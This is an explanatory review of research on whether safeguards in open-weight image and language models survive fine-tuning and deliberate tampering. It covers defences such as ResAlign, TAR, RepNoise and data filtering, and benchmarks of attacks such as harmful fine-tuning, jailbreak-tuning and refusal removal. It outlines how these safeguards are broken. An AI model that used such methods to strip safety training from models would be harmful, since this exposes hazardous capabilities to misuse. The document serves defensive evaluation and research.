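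Editing a 3D-rendered style adapter for DreamShaper, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion, cut the nudity rate from 63 to 2 percent. Across three base models and two style adapters, rates fell from between 28 and 74 percent to between 2 and 13 percent. Pictures matched ordinary prompts about as well as before. When the researchers merged the edited adapter with one for changing people's clothes, the rate was 8 percent, compared with 70 percent for the unedited version. The extra steps for robustness may not matter much, because in an ablation the version without them produced nudity only 2 percent of the time.

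To do this, the edited adapter has to offset the base model's ability to draw nudity, whereas the Pokémon adapter offset a safeguard. The protection lasts only while the adapter is attached, though this may be enough for someone who mainly wants to keep their face out of explicit pictures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the edit survives further fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that someone could train a new adapter on pictures made with the protected one.

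### Simulating the user's training before release

A developer can design the model itself to keep its safeguards after fine-tuning. Unlike Modular LoRA, this doesn't depend on users cooperating. For language models, Hsiung and colleagues focus on the original safety data, which developers control and most defences don't address. In their tests, choosing safety data unlike the later fine-tuning task lowered compliance with harmful requests by up to 10.3 points.

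The image method ResAlign goes further by rehearsing the user's fine-tuning while it erases a concept. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, minimize

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at denoising harmful pictures, and $R$ penalizes changes to its output on harmless prompts. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ denotes the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning that starts from $\theta$. The bracketed term is the new idea, and it measures how much harmful ability this fine-tuning restores.

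To reduce this term, the developer needs to know how a change in the starting weights $\theta$ would affect the finished weights. Following every training step backwards would take far too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the finished weights as the minimum of the user's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the start:

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

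This gives an equation for the required gradient, $x$, that involves only the finished weights:

$$\Big(H + \frac{1}{\gamma} I\Big)\,x = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the user's loss. In a direction where that loss has curvature $h$, the solution is the ordinary gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$ divided by $1 + \gamma h$. Where the curvature is high, fine-tuning ends in nearly the same place wherever it starts, so changing the starting point has little effect.

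Each simulation uses a random sample of pictures and random settings, including the learning rate, optimizer, number of steps (5 to 30) and whether it uses full training or LoRA. The procedure takes about an hour on one high-end graphics chip, compared with 14 minutes for ESD.

In the main test, the researchers erased sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained all the weights of its image network for 200 steps on one of two harmless datasets, DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB. A detector found sexual content in 36.0% of the unmodified model's pictures.

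| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

ResAlign had the lowest rate in every column, partly because it erases harmful content more thoroughly. Fine-tuning on DiffusionDB raised its rate by 6.7 points, only slightly less than RECE's 7.3. The drawback of this thoroughness is that ResAlign's default loss can turn images for harmful or related prompts into distorted mosaics. With ESD's gentler loss, ResAlign's rate was 6.1 percent before fine-tuning and 11.8 percent after LoRA training on DiffusionDB.

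Users could still customize the model. After DreamBooth training on pictures of a dog, 0.2 percent of test pictures contained sexual content, and the new pictures resembled the dog nearly as closely as the unmodified model's did (0.861 against 0.876 on one similarity measure). Results were similar for a face, an art style and Pokémon.

Most of the benefit came from varying the simulated data. Without simulation, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7 percent. Simulating a single fixed case lowered it only to 18.3 percent. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2 percent, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9 percent. A developer who guesses wrong about users' data might therefore lose much of the protection. The DiffusionDB result may overstate how well the method works, because the simulations used other examples from the same collection.

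ResAlign's simulations seem to protect against the particular directions that customization takes. Because they let the weights move for several steps, they can also account for some of the bending that Springer and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by finding a flat region of the weights, but this seems less likely. If a user's update were a small random displacement, the average rise in harm would depend on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so reducing the curvature would reduce the harm. However, random displacements would rarely damage a safeguard, and Guo and colleagues' flattened language models still lost their refusals.

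### Keeping an erasure out of stable attention heads

*Erased but Recoverable* proposes a different way for developers to prepare a model, called SHACE. Li and colleagues, who are not the team behind ResAlign, think customization easily undoes an erasure stored in the attention heads it changes least, so SHACE keeps the erasure out of those heads.

1. The developer fine-tunes the unmodified model on unrelated subjects (a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower) with three customization methods and saves the model every 200 steps.
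2. At each save, the developer compares every head's output with its output at the start. If $U_0$ and $U_s$ hold the eight main directions of the output at the start and at save $s$, and $m_0$ and $m_s$ are its average sizes, the two measures are

$$\frac{\lVert U_0^{\top} U_s \rVert^2}{8} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\log\frac{m_s}{m_0}\right|$$

3. A head ranks highly if the first number stays near 1 and the second near 0 in every run, including the worst one. The developer selects the top 30.
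4. The developer then erases the concept with a loss like ESD's, using several prompts and 200 generated pictures of the concept. At each step, the method sets the gradient to zero for the rows and columns of the attention matrices that belong to the selected heads, so only the other weights change.

To test SHACE, the researchers erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the model with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog for 200 steps. The table shows how often a classifier found a gun before and after the dog training. UDA and P4D are tests that search for unusual prompts that can bring guns back.

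| Method | Ordinary prompts | UDA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 47 → 24 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 8 → 14 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 64 → 70 | 26 → 10 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 15 → 16 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 20 → 22 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 8 |

SHACE had the lowest rate after training in all three tests. Two methods resisted P4D better after the dog training than before it. ESD's rate fell from 47 to 24 percent, and Forget-Me-Not's fell from 26 to 10 percent. Both became more vulnerable on the other two tests, so these drops are weak evidence that customization made them safer. The P4D prompts might work less well on the changed model if the researchers found them using the earlier weights.

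The small differences on ordinary prompts mean little. Most of the scores are multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 test prompts, so SHACE's 6 percent and ResAlign's 8 percent may differ by only one picture. SHACE's lead was clearer with two customization methods that it hadn't used to rank heads, where guns appeared in 4 percent of its pictures, against 12 and 14 percent for ResAlign.

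With SHACE, the rate of detected nudity rose from 2 to 6 percent on ordinary prompts and from 14 to 26 percent on UDA. With ResAlign, it rose from 12 to 14 percent on ordinary prompts and stayed at 38 percent on UDA. SHACE was safer at the end, but ResAlign's erasure changed less. These rates aren't comparable with those from ResAlign's own tests, because the detector here also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies.

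### Whether the stable heads explain the result

The ablations test whether it matters which heads the developer protects. All of these versions erased guns and then trained on the dog.

| Heads left unchanged during erasure | Ordinary prompts | UDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
| 20 most stable | 4 → 4 | 14 → 18 |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 50 most stable | 6 → 6 | 20 → 22 |
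| 30 at random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

Protecting some heads made a large difference, but on ordinary prompts it didn't seem to matter which ones. Guns returned in 4 percent of pictures when the researchers protected random heads or the least stable ones, slightly less than with SHACE. Protecting the stable heads worked much better on UDA, but most of that gap existed before the dog training. That training raised rates by 6 points with the stable heads, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable. The choice of heads therefore seems to affect how thorough the erasure is more than how long it lasts.

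These results support the method better than the explanation for it. Restricting an erasure to fewer weights may help it persist for some reason unrelated to stability. Adding the same head protection to ordinary ESD also helped, with guns returning in 10 percent of pictures instead of 24 percent, but that test did not include a comparison with random heads.

SHACE seems to interfere little with customization. When a model modified with SHACE was trained on a dog, a person or a vase, its pictures resembled the new subject about as closely as those from an unmodified model. Most of the extra work falls on the developer, who has to repeat the ranking for every new base model, using three customization methods, five subjects and several random seeds.

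SHACE and ResAlign are both designed for users who aren't trying to restore the erased content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit a model's weights, can't generally guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on it. ResAlign's developers think perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because a model that can learn what a new dog looks like from a few pictures can learn forbidden content the same way.

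## Training a model to resist tampering

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives deliberate attempts to train or edit it away. This is harder than persisting through ordinary fine-tuning, because someone who wants pictures of a particular dog stops training once the dog looks right, while an attacker can keep changing the method until the safeguard fails.

No safeguard withstands unlimited effort, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it says who is attacking, with what budget, and what counts as success. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to the way safes are rated. A safe with a TL-15 rating can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. (Qi also led the 2023 experiments with Alpaca and Dolly.)

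### Who attacks, and what counts as success

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build new software around the model.
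- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the model's developer.

Even if ordinary users and skilled developers can't remove a safeguard, they may still get a version of the model without it, because a professional team can remove the safeguard and publish the result. Many people download such models. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists 437,000 downloads for one "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma 4 and 61,900 for a modified version of Qwen3.6. The number of users is probably smaller, since one person or program can download a model many times.

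The attacker also needs the model to remain useful after tampering. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count tampering as successful only if the model answers more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. When they dropped the second condition and looked only for the most harmful answers, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 59 to 18 percent, so the tampered model may agree to any request but give little useful help.

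Defences also need to be tested on ordinary questions, because safety training that leaves a model unable to answer them makes the model of little use to anyone, including attackers.

### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known method of training for tamper resistance. Like ResAlign, TAR simulates later fine-tuning while building the safeguard, but it simulates an attack rather than harmless customization.

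The training has two levels. In the inner loop, TAR takes the current weights, $\theta$, and fine-tunes them as an attacker would, using an attack drawn from a prepared set. In the outer loop, it measures how much harmful ability the attacked model has and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. The whole objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

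The first term averages a loss over simulated attacks, and this loss is low when the model is still safe after the attack. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities by penalizing errors on harmless text and changes to the activations that this text produces.

TAR runs into the same memory problem as ResAlign when it works out how to adjust the starting weights. To avoid it, TAR writes the result of the attack as

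$$\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \text{attack}'(\theta)$$

and treats the second term as if it didn't depend on $\theta$. The gradient at the attacked weights can then be applied directly to the original ones. This is cheap, but it leaves out ResAlign's correction for curvature, so it exaggerates what the outer loop can achieve in steep directions.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to be crucial. TAR rewards the attacked model for high entropy on hazardous text, meaning that the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. With four options, each gets 25 percent, so the output gives no clue to the right answer. An obvious alternative is to reward large errors, but this is likely worse because a model can make large errors by confidently ranking the right answer last, which still requires knowing the right answer.

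TAR starts from a model that already has a simpler safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering itself. For hazardous biology, this initial safeguard trains the model so that its activations for dangerous text line up with random vectors. The resulting version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 25 percent, no better than guessing, on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. TAR's developers reported that the finished safeguard could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks.

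### Turning harmful knowledge into noise

*Representation Noising* (2024) presents a method, RepNoise, that aims to remove harmful information from the model's internal activations. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, its training objective has three parts. In simplified form, they are

$$L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}}$$

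The first term keeps the model good at harmless tasks. The second falls as the activations for harmful text come to resemble random noise. The third has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful text.

The noise term distinguishes RepNoise from ordinary refusal training, which targets only the model's output. If a layer produced the same kind of noise for every harmful text, later layers would have no information to distinguish the texts, and an attacker couldn't restore the ability by adjusting the last few layers. RepNoise applies the noise across the model's layers to prevent the information from being recovered from any of them.

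RepNoise applies noise only to the answer, not to the question. The same question can be followed by a harmful answer or a refusal, so if the question were included, the harmful and harmless loss terms would pull its activations in opposite directions. The number of training examples greatly affected how well the defence worked, and repeated passes through the same examples seemed to weaken it.

The defended model reportedly still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions after attacks with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. RepNoise's developers acknowledged that a high enough learning rate could break it.

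### Slowing the attacker's training

Another option is to leave the knowledge in place and make further training fail. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues propose a "lock" that does this in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*.

The lock relies on a limit to the learning rate in gradient descent. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point along that direction by $1 - \alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable once $\alpha$ exceeds $2/h$. The same learning rate usually applies to every weight, so one direction with very high curvature can force small steps in every direction.

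A model with two weights shows how to create such a direction without changing what the model does. Suppose its output is $abx$, where $x$ is the input. The weights $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ give the same outputs as $a = 0.01$ and $b = 100$. When the model fits its data and $x$ is about 1 in size, the largest curvature of the squared-error loss is

$$a^2 + b^2$$

The curvature is 2 for the first pair and about 10,000 for the second, so the highest stable learning rate falls from 1 to 0.0002. At that rate, another weight in the model with a curvature of 1 would take about 3,500 steps to get halfway to its best value.

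The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs along its main directions. In a real network, the method makes the largest singular values much larger and adds a matrix that cancels the extra stretching, so the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding errors. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that this can raise the largest curvature above any level the developer chooses.

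The lock is meant to stop training on any task, harmful or not. It would therefore protect the model's safeguards only by preventing customization, which is one of the main reasons to release weights.

According to Papernotes' summary, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* proves that an attacker can get around any defence of this kind, though doing so increases the model's size linearly. The extra expense may be modest for a professional team that can already afford to fine-tune a large model. The defence could still stop people who use standard tools and don't know how it works, unless someone else publishes a copy of the model without it.

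### Repeating the original tests

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR mostly by rerunning the attacks that each method's developers had reported. They used the released models and, at first, the developers' own code.

RepNoise's code had presented the harmful training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. For two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The originally reported results fell within the range of the reruns, so they were valid but showed only one of many possible outcomes.

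TAR also resisted attacks less well than first reported. In the originally reported results, two of three attacks failed completely, and the third raised the WMDP biology score only to about 45 percent. In later tests, the highest score for each attack over five runs was above 60 percent, close to the original Llama model's score.

An attacker can repeat a failed run and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging results over several runs therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is.

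Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used public training library instead of the developers' custom code. The attacks became more reliable against both defences, and RepNoise did no better than the undefended model.

TAR's headline result had another weakness: it averaged over all 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same training data with different settings. Only two attacks trained a LoRA adapter, and both largely broke the defence, as TAR's developers had found. Many customizers use LoRA, so this is a serious gap even without considering unusual attacks.

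The first public version of TAR failed a test that involved no training. It scored no better than guessing in the standard test format, but above 45 percent when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. The second version fixed this but became too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions. TAR also lowered the model's performance on a range of other tasks and made it answer some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

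### Suppression again

The most important experiment for the wider question tested whether RepNoise and TAR had removed harmful information from the models they defended. Qi and colleagues trained those models on harmless data, which contained none of that information.

The harmful ability largely came back in models trained with RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues tried two such sets, one that changed the model's persona and tone and one of Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected for their effect on safety. The TAR model recovered most of its score on hazardous biology after training on text that TAR's developers had chosen as safe to keep.

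These safeguards therefore seem to suppress harmful abilities rather than remove them. RepNoise's protection also failed to persist, even though the method was designed for a much harder test. Users wouldn't typically choose either set of 100 examples, but a user who trains a persona might have data quite like the first set.

Qi and colleagues also found a reason why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. TAR's simulated attacks may have trained the model to disrupt fine-tuning instead of removing its biology knowledge. This resembles the spectral lock, though TAR's developers didn't intend it.

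Qi and colleagues note that such defences can still be useful if they make attacks harder or survive ordinary customization, as long as their developers claim no more than that.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Few of these defences had faced the same tests, which made them hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other teams test them, the best last only several hundred.

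TamperBench applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two are benign fine-tuning, one with an adapter and one with all the weights. For each model and attack, it tests 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score by more than 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

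A language model scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Six malicious kinds of fine-tuning ranked as follows.

| Kind of tampering | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
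| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual harmful fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply with particular kinds of jailbreak prompt. The differences at the top of the ranking are small, so the ranking matters less than the serious weakness found in all 21 models, each of which had a worst-case score above 0.74. An attack on the model's internal activations did less damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability.

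In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had added a defence. Of these defences, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12, but it cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 percent to 18 percent before any attack. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 24 percent when a language model graded the full responses instead.

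The loss of ability makes TAR's safety result harder to interpret. A model that answers ordinary questions badly will probably also give less specific and convincing answers to harmful ones, which lowers its harmfulness score. The 10 percent limit doesn't correct for this, because it is measured from each model's own state before the attack, when the defence had already reduced its ability.

CRL, a defence that trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless text, had almost no effect on the malicious attacks. The worst-case score was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it. But for benign fine-tuning, CRL lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26 without reducing the model's ability, so it can still help ordinary users.

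### When the attack is weaker

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, brought the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10 percent, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data mix did similar damage, so the data or settings, rather than the defence, may have caused CTRL's low scores. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

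The team then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data, and adjusted the settings of two defences to suit it. The figures are harmfulness scores after this attack.

| Defence | Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Every version of these defences still ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength attack. The weak attack is closer to an accident in which a user's large dataset happens to contain a few harmful examples. Booster might prevent that kind of damage on some models, though Hossain and colleagues chose its settings using the same attack they tested it on.

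Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models defended with TAR and a second method also failed under interventions that involve no training. These interventions raised the models' harmful compliance to between 16 and 96 percent.

TamperBench tested only safeguards that make a model refuse. An attacker would face a different problem with a model that never learned the dangerous material because its developers filtered it out of the pretraining data.

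### Measuring what a safeguard was hiding

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and estimate how dangerous the model would then be. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this and defines the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

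The most direct test would ask for help with realistic attacks and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use an approximation instead:

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{accuracy on WMDP} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests. Its effective capability is the product of the two, 0.035. If it lost its safeguards and complied with 95 percent of the requests, its effective capability would be 0.665, and the gap would be 0.63.

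WMDP questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also takes the answer from the probabilities of the four options, which gives a result even when the model would have refused. This separates the model's knowledge from its tendency to refuse. But the formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so a model that has no relevant knowledge and complies with everything would score 0.25.

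Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap between what a model does with its safeguards and without them grew with model size. Larger models generally know more, so removing their refusals exposes more, and easily removed safeguards become a bigger problem as models improve.

In 2025 the researchers found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models this way. Any safety tests the companies published covered models with the safeguards still in place.

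### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI published such a test of its open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Such an attacker would be roughly like a professional team with unusual resources. The researchers used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which few outsiders could match.

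The first step was further training to remove the model's refusals. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI therefore didn't claim that its safeguards would hold, and based its decision to release the model on what the model could do without them.

The researchers then trained gpt-oss further in each field and compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, this means giving a novice substantial help with creating a known biological threat, beyond what is already available. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level.

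In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's own tests, the model beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the rest. It answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

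In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On longer exercises in a simulated computer network, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up too early, which more training on cybersecurity didn't fix.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model didn't reach the High level in either field. OpenAI released the weights.

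### How far such a test can reassure

This kind of test can remain valid even if a safeguard fails, which is its main advantage over a claim of tamper resistance. But like such a claim, it depends on how hard the testers tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools fairly simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which a determined attacker might try to do. Most of their biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work.

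The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven too. The team gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so the other models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk.

A more basic objection is that relative risk is a poor standard when every developer uses it. Each new model can be only slightly more capable than those already available, but a series of such releases can lead to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues raise this point themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues make the same argument about open-weight releases in general and recommend that developers regularly review the releases' cumulative effect.

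Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers simulate tampering before release and judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it. If the risk is too high for an open release but still manageable, they suggest opening access in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published in 2026 only after selected security partners had tested the model and the company had completed its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example isn't independent evidence that the approach works. Staged access gives a developer time to find problems and change course, but only until the weights are public.

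## Leaving harmful knowledge out of pretraining

A developer who can't reliably remove knowledge from a model can try to leave it out of pretraining. If the pretraining text contains nothing about engineering viruses, later fine-tuning on poems or legal letters has no hidden ability to bring back. This approach also helps test why safeguards are fragile. Pretraining uses gradient descent, as most safety tuning does, so if gradient descent caused the fragility, fine-tuning should undo a knowledge gap left by pretraining about as easily as it undoes a refusal.

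### Filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biology relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology, flags any document containing at least two of them. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed without further review.
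2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and rejects those that score above a threshold.

Building and running both stages added 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training. The greater drawback is that the filter also discards harmless text. On one test set, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

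The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material that included many scientific papers. The strictest filter removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the first phase and 9.4 percent in the second. Other versions used the classifier to keep some flagged documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, but found the test easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three language models could all answer about a third of the questions from the answer choices alone. The researchers removed those questions and also made a second version, in which the model rates each possible answer separately so that it can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

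| Filtering | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist in both phases | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, then both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored close to random guessing on the second version, but about ten points above that level on multiple choice. Some of that gap may come from leftover knowledge, and some from skill at eliminating unlikely options. General ability hardly changed. The strictest filter lowered the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points, while two of the filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one on average. That improvement came largely from a single reading test, so it may be due to chance.

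### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from hazardous-biology papers, including papers that some of the test questions were based on. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained LoRA adapters. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which trains adapters to scramble the model's activations on harmful text. They also tested a version that adds training against attacks on those activations. They left out TAR because of the computation it requires and its side effects. The filtered models withstood retraining better than the models with either safeguard, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier post-training methods.

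The contrast was clearest when the researchers repeated the procedure with harmless Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Both kinds of model had the same later training, so the difference must come from what their weights contained beforehand.

Ten thousand steps isn't a large obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect getting good data to be harder than running the steps, since WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would probably cost more.

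The strictest filter also removed far more text than the attack put back. If the rejected documents were of average length, it discarded about 42 billion tokens in the first phase, more than a hundred times as many as the attack used. Most of that text probably had little to do with weapons, but the comparison suggests that the models resisted the attack because they had a great deal to learn, and they would presumably learn it given enough material.

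### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that rejects whole documents discards much useful text and can miss a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise ordinary article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier to flag individual tokens instead. They then either skipped the loss on the flagged tokens, so that the tokens remain in the model's context but it doesn't learn to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

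The researchers' models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried instead to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Filtering out tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering out documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

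These trends are encouraging, but larger models may also learn more from the harmful material that filtering misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models will need more thorough filtering. They also report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for some niche topics, and that one implementation was ineffective for gpt-oss. Knowledge useful for both attack and defence, as in cybersecurity, may be especially hard to separate.

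### What a filtered model can still do

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. A search tool could supply similar text, so filtering offers little protection when the dangerous material is easy to find. The researchers note that in such cases the model may add little, because the person could find the material themselves.

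Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, and combining it with filtering worked better against several attacks. But no combination protected against fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

Filtering is also better at keeping facts out of a model than at shaping how the model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues (2025), one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After 1,218 steps of training on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered model was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

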